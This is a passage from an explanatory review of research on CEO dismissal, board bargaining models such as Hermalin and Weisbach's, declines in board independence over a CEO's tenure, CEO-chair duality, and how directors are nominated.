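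Another possible explanation is that a board might focus on recent results to keep the CEO working hard, since a CEO who could rely on old successes would have less reason to make an effort. Directors' private information would also make old results look less important than they were, because directors who kept a CEO after a terrible year probably knew something favorable that outsiders did not. But private information should help boards reach a settled view sooner, so it cannot explain why they keep reacting to new results late in a CEO's tenure.

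Boards may also be too impatient. *CEO Turnover-Performance Sensitivity in Private Firms* found that public companies replace their CEOs more often than private ones, and more readily after poor performance. Yet performance improved more at the private companies after a change of CEO, controlling for prior performance. The difference appeared to be partly due to short-sighted investors in public companies. High sensitivity to performance is therefore not always a sign of good oversight.

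A good record seems to protect a CEO for only a few years, but during that time it may protect against dismissal for misconduct as well as for weak results. Jenter and Lewellen studied CEOs who were in office during accounting fraud, backdating of stock options and similar misconduct. Misconduct raised the estimated rate of performance-induced turnover from 6.2 to 16.5 percent a year. But it had no significant effect on turnover when performance was very high, and they infer that boards are willing to forgive misconduct if performance is good enough. However, the sample included only 412 such CEOs, few of whom would have had outstanding results, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

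### Dismissal for bad luck

A sensible board should not blame its CEO for a recession. If an oil company's shares fall by 30 percent when the oil price collapses, and its competitors' shares fall by as much, the loss is little evidence of how well the CEO performed. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s generally found that boards ignored such shocks when deciding whether to dismiss a CEO.

Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 3,365 CEO departures between 1993 and 2009, of which they classified 875 as forced. They estimated the part of each company's return that its industry's performance could predict, treated the remainder as specific to the company, and found that both parts predicted dismissal. The probability of forced turnover doubled when the industry part fell from its 90th to its 10th percentile. A weak stock market had a similar but smaller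 effect.

Industry performance affected dismissals mainly among CEOs who were doing worse than their competitors. Boards fired far fewer of these CEOs in good times than in bad. A booming industry may therefore protect mediocre CEOs, which would be at least as worrying as dismissing good ones in a slump.

Jenter and Kanaan give three possible explanations. A CEO's actions may also affect competitors, for example in an industry with only a few large companies, which would make the CEO partly responsible for the industry's performance. Downturns may reveal weaknesses that good times hide, or may require different skills from a CEO. Finally, boards may mistake bad luck for bad management, which is the only one of the three explanations that clearly involves a failure of oversight.

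Fee and colleagues replied in the published 2018 version of their paper that the link between industry performance and turnover is weak and fragile. In the 2015 draft, which covers 60,816 company-years from 1991 to 2007, about 11.4 percent of CEOs left each year in the worst-performing fifth of industries and 11.6 percent in the best-performing fifth. For departures that the press described as forced, the rates were 1.2 and 1.0 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

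Fee and colleagues then tried nine combinations of three definitions of turnover and three measures of returns. A company's performance relative to its industry was highly significant in all nine. Industry performance was significant in only one, which used press reports to identify dismissals and untransformed yearly returns to measure performance. Jenter and Kanaan had made similar choices. Fee and colleagues distrust both methods because journalists may be more likely to call a departure forced when performance is bad, and untransformed returns give great weight to a few extreme years.

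A simulation supported the second criticism. Fee and colleagues generated artificial data in which boards ignored industry performance, and analyzed it 1,000 times with untransformed returns and a standard statistical model. The test should have produced a false industry effect in about 5 percent of runs, but it produced one in 26 percent of runs for ordinary turnover and in an even higher share for openly forced departures.

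Jenter and Kanaan's effect survived their robustness checks, such as allowing each industry or company to respond differently to its competitors' performance, but those particular checks do not address the problems with press reports and extreme returns. In Fee and colleagues' reply, the estimates for openly forced departures among S&P 1500 companies had the same sign as Jenter and Kanaan's under all three measures of returns, although only one was significant. But Fee and colleagues had so few dismissals to study that they could have missed a moderate effect.

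Fee and colleagues found one clear exception, the financial industry between 2008 and 2011, where poor industry performance predicted turnover even after their stricter checks. CEOs there left at about twice the rate in 2008 as in the other three years. Banks may have needed different leaders during the crisis, or the government bailouts may have put political pressure on their boards. Outside that episode, the estimate that dismissals double in poorly performing industries is probably too high, but the effect of a company's own poor performance appears under every method that Fee and colleagues tried.

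## How a successful chief executive bargains for a weaker board

Directors have little reason to replace a CEO who is doing well. Good results may also protect a CEO less directly, by giving the CEO more say over who sits on the board. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) built the standard model of this effect in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*. They asked how boards can monitor CEOs effectively, as many do, when CEOs partly control the choice of directors. In their model, a CEO's influence over that choice depends on how able the CEO seems compared with potential successors, so good results increase it and poor results reduce it.

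### The order of events

Adams and colleagues describe the model in stages:

1. The company operates for a period under its CEO, and the board uses the results to update its estimate of the CEO's ability.
2. The board either dismisses the CEO and hires a replacement, or bargains with the CEO over future pay and the membership of the board.
3. The board decides whether to take a second, costly look at the ability of whoever is now CEO. A more independent board is more inclined to look.
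4. If the board looks, it decides again whether to keep the CEO.
5. The company earns its final profits, which are higher on average under an abler CEO.

A CEO whom the board already intends to keep can only lose from the second look, because good news changes nothing and bad news could lead to dismissal from a job that the CEO values for more than the pay. The CEO therefore prefers directors who are unlikely to look. The directors would rather stay independent, but they also want to keep someone who seems better than anyone they could hire. A newly hired CEO lacks this leverage because of the model's assumption that many candidates compete for the post.

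The bargaining need not be explicit. A CEO might suggest a friend for a vacant seat, and the directors might agree because they do not want to annoy someone they would struggle to replace.

### Why the board gives up independence before money

The CEO can ask for higher pay, a friendlier board or both. Adams and colleagues explain why the board gives way more easily on independence. The current directors think their level of independence is about right. At that level, the benefit of slightly more monitoring just equals the burden of the extra effort, so monitoring slightly less leaves them almost no worse off. Their loss grows roughly with the square of the concession, so doubling the concession roughly quadruples the loss. By contrast, even the first extra dollar of pay costs the company a full dollar.

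A CEO with a strong record should therefore have both higher pay and a less independent board. In this model, the CEO's perceived ability causes both, though critics of corporate boards often take the combination as a sign that the weak board caused the high pay. Tests of the model on board data have given mixed results.

### What a second look is worth

Hermalin (2003), in *Trends in Corporate Governance*, worked out the mathematics of the second look in a related model without bargaining. Before looking, the board believes that the CEO's ability follows a normal distribution with mean μ and precision τ. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher τ means the board is more certain. Looking produces a signal y, which equals the CEO's true ability plus random noise with precision s. Hermalin sets the expected ability of a replacement, after allowing for the disruption of a sudden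 change, at zero, so μ measures how much better the CEO seems than a successor.

If the board obtains the signal, its new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the signal:

new estimate = (τμ + sy) / (τ + s)

The board dismisses the CEO if the new estimate is below zero, which happens when

y < −τμ / s

The higher the CEO's standing, the worse the news must be to cause a dismissal.

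Let V be the expected ability of whoever runs the company after the board has looked and acted on the result. It is

V = μΦ(μ/k) + kφ(μ/k), where k = √(s / (τ(τ + s)))

Here k measures how far a look is likely to move the board's estimate. Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density, and Φ(μ/k) is the chance that the CEO keeps the job after a look. V is always greater than μ because the board can keep the CEO after good news and replace them after bad news. The gain from looking is V − μ.

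Directors have to spend effort to obtain the signal. Hermalin gives each board a level of diligence, δ, which is the weight its directors put on the company's earnings relative to that effort. Diligence is lower if more of the directors are insiders, if they are busy, if they have close ties to the CEO, or if they fear that making trouble will cost them seats on other boards. The board chooses the probability p of obtaining the signal, at a cost of c(p), and its best choice satisfies

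δ(V − μ) = c′(p)

The left side is the directors' benefit from a small increase in p, and the right side is the cost of the extra effort.

### A worked example

Suppose both precisions equal 1, diligence is 3, and the cost of looking with probability p is p²/2. The marginal cost is then p, so the board looks with probability 3(V − μ).

For a CEO with an estimated ability of 0.5, the cutoff for the signal is −0.5. A signal of −0.4 would lower the board's estimate to 0.05, and the board would keep the CEO. A signal of −0.6 would lower the estimate to −0.05, and the board would dismiss the CEO. The signal has a 24 percent chance of falling below the cutoff. V is about 0.600, so the gain from looking is 0.100 and the board looks with a probability of 30 percent. The overall chance of dismissal is 30 percent of 24 percent, or about 7 percent.

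The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Estimated ability (μ) | Precision (τ) | Diligence (δ) | Gain from looking | Chance that the board looks | Chance of dismissal after a look | Overall chance of dismissal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.282 | 85% | 50% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.100 | 30% | 24% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.025 | 7.5% | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.022 | 6.5% | 11% | 0.7% |
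| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.100 | 15% | 24% | 3.6% |

The first three rows involve no bargaining. As the CEO's standing rises from 0 to 1, the chance of dismissal falls from 42 percent to less than 1 percent, because the board expects to learn less that would change its mind and so investigates less often. In the fourth row, the CEO seems no more able than in the second, but the board is more certain of its estimate, which alone cuts the chance of dismissal by about 90 percent.

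Only the last row includes bargaining. There, a CEO with an estimated ability of 0.5 has used that standing to halve the board's diligence, which cuts the chance of dismissal from 7.2 to 3.6 percent. If the same CEO had started with an estimated ability of 0, the risk would have fallen by about 39 percentage points in total, about 35 from the improved record and fewer than 4 from bargaining. A very low dismissal rate among successful CEOs is therefore weak evidence that they have captured their boards.

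The example also shows how directors who think they are bargaining in good faith can give up too much monitoring, because they lose less from it than shareholders do. If the board in the second row looked 10 percent less often, the CEO's risk of dismissal would fall by 10 percent, but the directors would lose only about 1 percent of their net benefit from monitoring, because they would also save effort. The shareholders don't share that saving, so they would lose 10 percent of their benefit. If the board looked half as often, the directors would lose a quarter of their net benefit and the shareholders half of theirs.

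Weaker monitoring may also lead the CEO to work less. Hermalin extends the model to let the CEO improve the signal through extra effort. A CEO whom the board is unlikely to reassess gains little from this, so effort falls as the board becomes less diligent. Effort also falls as the CEO's estimated ability rises.

### What the model leaves out

Hermalin assumes that a CEO's ability never changes, so a longer record makes the board more certain of that ability, as in the fourth row of the table. But real boards keep reacting to the last few years of results, as they would if ability changed over time. A successful CEO's protection from dismissal, and the bargaining power that comes with it, should therefore fade faster than the model implies.

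Hermalin also assumes that the CEO and the board know equally little about the CEO's ability, because success depends on how well the person fits the job, which neither side can know in advance. If CEOs knew more, those who knew that their good results were luck would want a friendly board the most. The board could then treat a demand for friendlier directors as a warning sign, but it learns nothing from that demand when both sides have the same information.

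A CEO who works harder to improve the signal does not fool the board, because the directors expect the extra effort and allow for it. Adams and colleagues discuss a model by Dominguez-Martinez and others in which the CEO has more control over what the board learns. The CEO knows whether a project is worthwhile, but the board does not. If the board dismisses only CEOs who undertake no project, a CEO will undertake a bad one to keep the job, provided they care more about the job than about the expected loss. The board may tolerate some bad projects because the results reveal how able the CEO is, which gives it a further reason not to dismiss a CEO after an obvious mistake.

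All of these models also treat the directors as one person with one set of preferences. In Warther's model, which Adams and colleagues also discuss, each director has private information about the CEO, and a director who voices doubts risks losing their seat if the others do not agree. Several directors could then have doubts that none of them mentions, even if the CEO has never bargained over an appointment.

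### Why rules on independence may achieve little

In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the CEO's leverage comes from being hard to replace. Requiring more directors without formal ties to the company does not change that. The CEO and the board can comply by choosing people without such ties who are busy, grateful for the seat or reluctant to make trouble. In an earlier version of the paper, Hermalin and Weisbach (1996) applied the model to proposals for regulating corporate governance. The model implies that reforms should achieve little if they leave bargaining power unchanged.

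Finding a better successor would have a larger effect. Because μ is measured relative to a replacement, a stronger replacement has the same effect as a weaker CEO. In the worked example, if the CEO's estimated ability is 1 and the directors find a candidate 0.5 better than the usual replacement, the chance of dismissal rises from 0.6 to 7.2 percent, before counting the effect of the CEO's weaker bargaining position. Paying directors in shares could also help, by giving them more reason to care about earnings. Hermalin cites surveys in which 6 percent of US companies granted outside directors stock and 14 percent granted them options in 1989. In 1997, 84 percent used some form of stock-based pay for them.

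*How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value* (Celentano, 2020) estimated how the effects of changing the rules differ from those of changing bargaining power. Celentano extended Hermalin and Weisbach's model to many periods and fitted it to data on 2,181 US companies from 1998 to 2014. This method, structural estimation, infers unobservable quantities such as bargaining power by finding the values that make the model's behavior match the data. Celentano estimated that boards had only 5.9 percent of the bargaining power and CEOs had the rest.

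In Celentano's simulations, giving boards and CEOs equal bargaining power raised board independence by 56 percent, roughly tripled monitoring, and about doubled the dismissal rate, which was 2.3 percent a year in the data. Shareholder value rose by 10.4 percent. Rules on board membership had much smaller effects. Celentano counted directors as independent only if they had no formal ties and had served for no more than nine years. Requiring five such directors on a board of nine raised monitoring by 8.8 percent and shareholder value by 0.8 percent. Requiring only one raised shareholder value by 0.2 percent, partly because nearly all boards already had one.

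These simulations show what the model implies and are not evidence from actual reforms. The estimate of bargaining power depends heavily on the level of CEO pay, and the model assumes that a CEO who leaves gets only the wage already agreed. If high pay partly reflects attractive offers from elsewhere, boards have more bargaining power than Celentano estimates, and equalizing bargaining power would achieve less. The model also fits the timing of dismissals imperfectly. It predicts that boards dismiss 1.9 percent of CEOs a year in their fourth to sixth years, but the actual figure was 3.5 percent.

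### When shareholders may want a friendly board

Some economists argue that shareholders may prefer a board that is slow to dismiss the CEO. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2003) base one such argument on directors' dual role of advising and judging the CEO. In their draft model, the CEO has information about the company that would help the board advise on a large investment, such as entering a new market. Sharing it leads to better advice but also helps the board assess the CEO's ability, which can only hurt a CEO whose job is currently safe.

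Suppose, to simplify, that a CEO owns 1 percent of a company and that good advice from the board would add $100 million to the company's value. The CEO would gain $1 million from the advice. If keeping the job is worth $20 million to the CEO, they will share the information the board needs only if doing so raises the chance of dismissal by less than 5 percentage points. Shareholders who want the CEO to share it can provide a larger stake or choose a board that monitors less closely.

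The published version, *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), keeps the draft's conflict between advice and monitoring but leaves out the replacement of the CEO. Instead, the CEO is reluctant to share information because an informed board monitors more intensively. Both versions consider the two-tier boards used in parts of Europe, where one board manages and another supervises. Separating advice from monitoring lets the CEO ask for advice without giving evidence to the people who may dismiss the CEO. In the 2003 draft, making directors more independent could therefore hurt shareholders under a single board, but not under a two-tier one.

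A second argument concerns the CEO's incentive to put effort into the company. Almazan and Suarez (2003) found in *Entrenchment and Severance Pay in Optimal Governance Structures* that some entrenchment, combined with generous severance pay, can be desirable. Adams and colleagues give a simpler version. A CEO can make an effort that makes the current strategy more likely to succeed. Later, an opportunity may arise that would require a new CEO. A strong board can then threaten dismissal and force the CEO to accept much worse terms, whether or not the CEO made the effort. A weak board can dismiss only a CEO who did not make it, because only then is the new opportunity clearly better.

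For example, suppose the action leaves the CEO worse off by 1, the job is worth 10, and the chance of a new opportunity is 20 percent. Under a strong board, the CEO gains nothing from the action. Under a weak board, the action has a 20 percent chance of protecting the job, for an expected gain of 2. This is more than the 1 the CEO gives up, so the CEO takes the action. According to Adams and colleagues, Laux (2008) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where boards differ in independence instead of strength.

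More diligent boards may also have to pay their CEOs more. Hermalin finds that a CEO under such a board works harder and has a less secure job, and will want higher pay in return.

Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, extend the argument about board advice to cases where CEOs can consult AI in private. In their model, a CEO who asks the board for help reveals that they could not solve the problem alone, which makes dismissal more likely. An AI system that can solve some problems gives the CEO less reason to ask. Shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board, so that the CEO will still bring problems to it, and dismissals become rarer. Because the job is safer, shareholders can pay the CEO less, so the CEO is no better off. The company is also worth less. If AI instead makes the CEO more skilled, the board still becomes friendlier but the company gains.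 Giving directors AI only partly offsets the shift toward a friendlier board, unless it improves their abilities much more than the CEO's.

### Do these models excuse capture?

A captured board could use any of these arguments to defend itself. Directors who never challenge the CEO can say they are encouraging openness, and nobody outside the boardroom can easily check. The models show that a friendly board can benefit shareholders under certain conditions, but not that those conditions are common.

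The best explanation for a friendly board depends partly on who made it friendly. In Adams and Ferreira's draft, shareholders decide before the CEO has any record how closely the board will monitor. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) describes a more recent model in which shareholders also appoint the directors, choosing between a friendly board with social ties to the CEO and an aggressive one made up of, for example, former regulators. But Celentano gives shareholders no active role, on the grounds that they usually just approve the company's candidates. If a board becomes friendlier after the CEO performs well, through seats that the CEO helped to fill, Hermalin and Weisbach's account fits better than the view that shareholders planned it. The argument about advice also fails if the directors have no useful advice to give.

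Adams and colleagues defend weak-looking boards more generally by arguing that competition should eliminate companies with needlessly bad arrangements, although they accept that survival does not prove an arrangement is optimal. Celentano's estimates suggest that this pressure is slight. In one simulation, boards did no monitoring beyond observing profits, and shareholder value fell by only 0.7 percent, a loss that a company could easily survive for decades.

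## Whether board independence falls as tenure grows

Hermalin and Weisbach's model implies that a board becomes less independent while a successful CEO is in office. Researchers can test this by tracking the share of independent directors each year and checking whether it falls as the CEO's tenure grows, since they cannot observe the bargaining itself.

### Why comparing companies is not enough

The easiest test is to compare many companies at one moment and see whether those with long-serving CEOs have less independent boards. They often do, but this does not show that any board changed. Suppose a family-controlled manufacturer has always had a board that is 50 percent independent and keeps each CEO for about 20 years, while a software company has always had a board that is 80 percent independent and changes its CEO every five years. A researcher who observes the manufacturer's CEO in year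 12 and the software company's in year 2 will find that ten extra years of tenure go with 30 percentage points less independence. That looks like a loss of 3 points a year, although neither board has changed. Less independent boards could also be the cause of long tenures, since friendly directors may dismiss fewer CEOs.

A test of whether board independence erodes therefore has to follow the same company over time. Ideally, it also follows each CEO through their own term, because a company's longest-serving CEOs may have started with friendlier boards than its other CEOs did.

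### Earlier comparisons between companies

Most of the early tests compared companies with one another. Baker and Gompers (2003), in *The Determinants of Board Structure at the Initial Public Offering*, studied 1,116 companies going public. Boards had fewer independent outsiders when the CEO had served longer or controlled more votes, and more when venture capitalists had invested, especially reputable ones. But when the measure was instead the share of all directors who were not insiders, a group that includes outsiders with business ties to the company, the relation with tenure was slightly positive and not statistically significant.

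*The determinants of corporate board size and composition* (Boone, Field and colleagues, 2007) followed companies for ten years after they went public. Boards were less independent where the CEO had more influence, measured by tenure and shareholdings. But boards became more independent as the companies grew and diversified, so a CEO who stayed through those years could easily have ended up with a more independent board than they started with.

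Bargaining could also affect how hard directors work without changing who sits on the board. Ryan and Wiggins (2004), in *Who is in whose pocket?*, found that boards with more outsiders gave directors more of their pay in shares and options. Companies with entrenched CEOs used less of this kind of pay, so their directors had less incentive to monitor. This fits the bargaining model but does not test whether independence falls with tenure.

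Linck, Netter and Yang (2008) found almost the opposite of what the model predicts. In *The determinants of board structure*, they examined nearly 7,000 companies between 1990 and 2004 and measured a CEO's influence by whether the CEO had also chaired the board the year before. Boards had a larger share of outsiders when the CEO had more influence, possibly because a board needs more outsiders to stand up to a powerful CEO.

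### Following the same companies for a century

Graham, Kim and Leary (2019), in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, built a much longer record, partly by copying the names of officers and directors by hand from old investment manuals. Their draft covers 87,734 company-years and more than 16,000 CEOs from 1918 to 2011, at companies listed on the New York and American stock exchanges. They left out banks, utilities and transport companies. They counted a director as independent if the director had never been an officer of the company and did not share the CEO's last name. The sources did not show business ties, so a director whose law firm worked for the company could still count as independent.

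To look for changes within companies, they compared each company with its own average and removed year-to-year changes common to all companies. They could not separate the effect of tenure from that of the calendar year in the same way for a single CEO, because both increase by one each year. Instead, they used the share of the CEO's eventual term already served, which removes differences between long-serving and short-serving CEOs.

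| What the estimate compares | Period | Change in independence per year of tenure (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different companies as well as the same company over time | 1996–2011 | −0.32 |
| The same company over time | 1996–2011 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Different companies as well as the same company over time | 1918–2011 | −0.24 |
| The same company over time | 1918–2011 | −0.14 |
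| The same CEO's term | 1918–2011 | −0.16 |

In the modern data, almost all of the relation between tenure and independence came from differences between companies. Over the full century, independence does fall within companies as tenure grows, but only by 0.14 percentage points a year. One seat on a board of ten is 10 percentage points, so at that rate it would take about 70 years of tenure for an insider to replace one independent director.

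The published version, *CEO-board dynamics* (2020), starts in 1920 and reaches the same main conclusions, including that tenure has a small effect. A June 2019 revision, which also starts in 1920, covers 86,946 company-years and estimates the effect at 0.15 points a year, or one seat in about 67 years. The two-year change in the sample therefore makes no practical difference.

### When the decline happens

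Board independence jumps when a new CEO arrives and then falls slowly. In the year a company promoted an insider to CEO, independence rose by about 0.6 percentage points, as the model predicts for a new CEO with no record to bargain with.

Succession contests could explain part of the jump. A company may put two or three executives on the board as candidates for the top job, and the losers often leave once the board has chosen. When Graham and colleagues excluded insiders who had joined the board in the two years before the change of CEO and left when it happened, most of the jump disappeared, but the later decline did not. They also looked at 96 cases in which the previous CEO had died or fallen seriously ill, which gave the company less time to arrange a contest. Independence rose by 1.6 points in those cases, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few.

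After the jump, independence hardly changed during an insider's first eight years. This is hard to explain with a model based on learning, since a board should learn most about a CEO in the first few years. The model can partly account for it, because monitoring is also most valuable while the board is still unsure. Among insiders who lasted at least 13 years, the decline started sooner and reached 2.4 points by year 12, or about a quarter of a seat.

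As the model predicts, independence fell over time under CEOs whose companies had earned above-median profits for their industry in their first three years, but not under other CEOs. When a company's return on assets had recently been about 7 percentage points further above its industry's than usual, its board lost an extra 0.2 points of independence that year. A boom in the whole industry had no significant effect. Graham and colleagues take this as a sign that CEOs gain influence by appearing capable, since a captured board would presumably also give way when the whole industry did well.

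Outside pressure also seems to stop or slow the decline. In *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, a summary of an earlier draft, Graham reports that the relation between tenure and independence disappeared after activist hedge funds targeted a company and weakened during recessions.

### Results that do not fit the model

A board's past independence predicts its later independence far better than the CEO's tenure does. Graham and colleagues found that a company whose board was one standard deviation more independent when first observed had a board about 7.9 points more independent in later years. A one-standard-deviation increase in CEO tenure, nearly six years, was associated with a board only 0.9 points less independent. Of the companies with boards in the least independent quarter, 58.5 percent were still in that quarter ten years later, and some of the difference between companies lasted for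 30 years.

Persistence is consistent with the model. Hermalin and Weisbach expected strong boards to choose strong successors, and a CEO who inherits a weak board can more easily keep it weak. But they did not work out how large this effect should be, and boards might persist for other reasons, such as the kind of business a company is in. The overall trend was also about seven times as large as the estimated effect of tenure, with average independence rising from about 60 percent in the mid-1990s to 75 percent in 2011, or roughly one percentage point a year.

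Board independence followed the opposite pattern when a company hired a CEO from outside, as about a third did. It fell by 2.8 points in the year of the hire, then recovered most of that loss over the next six years. The board knows least about an outsider, so the model predicts that independence would rise at that point. Graham and colleagues suggest that a newcomer needs directors who know the company, and needs them less after a few years in the job. If so, the need for advice outweighs the need for monitoring in these companies, at least for a while.

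The decline also seems to have stopped in recent decades. In 2003 the stock exchanges began to require majority-independent boards, which limited how far a CEO could weaken a board by adding insiders. From 2002 onward, the estimated loss was 0.05 points a year, but the margin of error includes both zero and the older rate of 0.14. The estimate for 1996 to 2011 is more precise and makes a loss of more than about 0.1 points a year unlikely.

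The rules may not explain all of the change, since the rate of decline varied long before they existed. In the draft, it was 0.23 points a year from 1918 to 1947, 0.04 from 1948 to 1977, and 0.11 from 1978 to 2011. The low figure for the middle period depends partly on the dates chosen. In the 2019 revision, the decline from 1951 to 1981 was 0.08 points a year and statistically significant.

### Did CEOs take the chair instead?

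If CEOs still have bargaining power but can no longer put insiders on the board, they may ask to chair the board themselves, an arrangement called chair duality. Controlling the agenda as chair would give the CEO influence even if every other director were independent.

Over the whole period, each extra year of tenure raised the chance that a CEO was also chair by 2.2 percentage points, a far larger change than the one in independence. From 2002 onward, the increase per year of tenure was about 2.7 points. Graham and colleagues see this as a sign that CEOs gained the chair as a substitute for a less independent board, which they could no longer get.

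Their other evidence for substitution is mixed. CEOs tended to become chair early in their terms, and board independence began to fall more steeply only after the share of CEOs who were chair had leveled off. They also report that, across the century, whether the CEO was chair depended more on tenure in periods when board independence depended on it less. Their figures support this only in part, because both relationships grew stronger from 1948–1977 to 1978–2011.

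The change after 2002 could also have a simpler explanation, which is that companies became more cautious about making new CEOs chair. Suppose that before the change, 45 percent of new CEOs and 67 percent of those with ten years' service also chaired the board, a difference of 2.2 points per year of service. If the share among new CEOs then fell to 40 percent, the difference would grow to 2.7 points a year, even though long-serving CEOs were no more likely to be chair than before. This is plausible because, in the draft's data, the share of CEOs who were also chairs fell from 64 percent in the 1990s to 57 percent in the following years.

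### The chair as a reward for a proven CEO

Boards may also have good reasons to make a CEO the chair. Jayaraman, Nanda and Ryan (2022), in *The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO–chair duality*, studied companies that "pass the baton", keeping the two posts separate at first and combining them after watching the new CEO for a time. The study used more than 18,000 company-years from 1995 to 2010 and followed the results as late as 2018.

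Several findings suggest that these boards were learning about the CEO. CEOs who outperformed their industry became chair sooner. The practice was more common in industries where companies differ widely, which makes it hard to judge a CEO against competitors. Company-specific share-price movements became smaller after the promotion, as expected if investors had become more certain about the CEO. Promotion also came faster on boards with fewer co-opted directors (those who joined after the CEO took office). It should have come more slowly on such boards if CEOs were simply taking the chair from boards they controlled.

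Investors seemed to welcome early promotions. When a CEO became chair within three years, the company's shares rose by 1.31 percent more than market movements would predict, while later promotions had no significant effect. But this does not show that combining the posts was harmless, because the price reaction reflects both the news that directors rated the CEO highly and the loss of oversight. If the news raised the share price by 2 percent and the loss of oversight lowered it by 0.7 percent, the shares would still rise by 1.3 percent.

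After the change, companies' profits held up against those of similar companies that had not changed their arrangement, but their share returns began to fall behind after two years. The shortfall was concentrated in industries where learning matters less because companies are alike, on boards with many co-opted directors, and among promotions before the 2002 reforms. CEOs who had waited longer for the chair also did worse afterward. Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that learning is the main reason for the practice, but they accept that it can lead to entrenchment.

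These findings also fit the bargaining model, because in that model a CEO's influence comes from what the board has learned. CEOs also became chair sooner when the whole industry did well, perhaps because boards feared losing them to another company. These CEOs seem to have gained bargaining power partly through luck, whereas industry booms had no significant effect on board independence.

CEOs who also chair their boards tend to have safer jobs. Graham and colleagues found that from 1960 to 2011, departures depended only about half as strongly on share returns for these CEOs as for others. This may be partly because boards give the chair to CEOs they already trust and would have been slow to dismiss anyway.

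### New directors in the same seats

The loss of formal independence is too small to explain why boards seldom dismiss long-serving CEOs. In deciding whether to replace the CEO, the least independent quarter of boards responded much less than other boards to falling profits, though about as much to falling share prices. But ten years of tenure lowered independence by only about 1.4 points, while companies typically differed from one another by 19 points.

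The figure of 0.14 points a year does not capture turnover among independent directors, whose share of the board can stay the same even if all of them are replaced. When an insider became CEO, an average of about one independent director joined the board in the first year and 0.8 to 0.9 in each year after that. By the sixth year after the appointment, these averages add up to about six newcomers, roughly the number of independent directors on the average board. Some would have replaced other newcomers, but by then most of the independent directors on a typical CEO's board could have joined during that CEO's tenure.

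If oversight weakens substantially, it probably does so through the choice of these newcomers, the chair, or directors' growing reluctance to challenge a CEO who has done well. Graham and colleagues found that share prices reacted more favorably when powerful CEOs died in office than when other CEOs did, a difference that is hard to explain by the loss of a seventh of a seat.

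## Who chooses the directors and how close they are to the chief executive

Replacing independent directors during a CEO's tenure weakens oversight only if the CEO influences who replaces them or the new directors feel loyal to the CEO for some other reason. Stock exchange rules have kept CEOs off the nominating committees of most listed companies since the mid-2000s. But CEOs can still suggest candidates, and some directors who pass every formal test of independence have worked or studied with the CEO.

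### From search to election

When a board needs a new director, its nominating committee searches for candidates, often with a search firm's help, and chooses a nominee or recommends one to the full board. The company then presents its nominees to shareholders, who almost always elect them, since rival candidates seldom run. The committee also decides whether to renominate existing directors, so a CEO with influence over the committee could threaten the seat of a director who opposes the CEO.

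The CEO can propose a name, ask a search firm to consider someone, or object to a candidate before the vote. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, write that CEOs at least approve the list of nominees.

Since 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required companies to disclose what kind of person first recommended each new independent director. In *Searching For Directors*, Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023) looked for this information on 20,746 directors who joined boards from 2010 onward and found it for only 26 percent. Among those, search firms had recommended 44 percent, existing independent directors 30 percent, the CEO 15 percent and other executives 5 percent. Most of the others joined through agreements with large shareholders or through mergers and similar deals. CEOs probably recommended a larger share than reported, because companies have a reason to hide CEO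 recommendations and Ferri and colleagues found some signs that they do.

They also checked whether each newcomer had a direct tie to the board, meaning that the newcomer had worked at the same company as an existing director or sat on another board with one. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Who recommended the director | Direct tie to anyone on the board | Share of those ties that include the CEO | Direct tie to the CEO, as a share of all recruits |
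| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search firm | 26% | 70% | about 18% |
| Independent directors | 42% | 49% | about 21% |
| CEO or other executives | 30% | 83% | about 25% |

New directors whom executives recommended were only somewhat more likely than the others to have a direct tie to the CEO. Even among those found by search firms, nearly one in five had such a tie. These figures leave out friendships that began outside work.

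Who recommends a director may still affect how that director behaves. Directors recommended by executives later faced more shareholder opposition in elections than those recommended by independent directors. They had not previously faced more opposition on other boards, so Ferri and colleagues infer that being recommended by executives made them friendlier to management. But some shareholders may have opposed these directors simply because the company disclosed that the CEO had recommended them.

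The CEOs' candidates had no more executive experience than the independent directors' candidates, and share prices did not react more favorably to their appointment. These findings give little support to the more innocent explanation that boards ask CEOs for names because CEOs know better candidates.

### When chief executives helped to run the search

CEOs used to take part openly in selecting directors. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied US board appointments from 1994 to 1996. They counted a CEO as involved if the CEO sat on the nominating committee or the company had none. Companies with involved CEOs appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest.

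Share prices also reacted significantly less favorably to the appointment of formally independent directors when the CEO was involved in choosing them, apparently because investors expected less from them. Shivdasani and Yermack found that these appointees more often sat on many other boards, which would leave them less time for this one. But CEOs powerful enough to sit on the committee may have led companies that differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that their involvement caused these differences.

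Companies were already starting to exclude CEOs from choosing directors. Using the same definition, Coles and colleagues found that 54 percent of CEOs at large, medium and small listed companies were involved in 1998, compared with 1.9 percent in 2010.

### What the 2003 listing rules changed

Most of the fall came after the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq adopted new rules in 2003, following the accounting scandals. The rules required a majority of independent directors and independent audit, compensation and nominating committees, though Nasdaq let a majority of the independent directors choose nominees if a company had no nominating committee. Most companies had to comply by October 31, 2004, and those with staggered boards, where only part of the board stands for election each year, had until the end of 2005.

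The rules created a useful test because some companies had to change and others already complied. Guo and Masulis (2013), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009. They compared the two groups before and after the rules, which removes the influence of events that affected both equally, such as new accounting laws. They also matched companies by industry and by their estimated likelihood of breaking each rule, and left out CEOs dismissed for misconduct.

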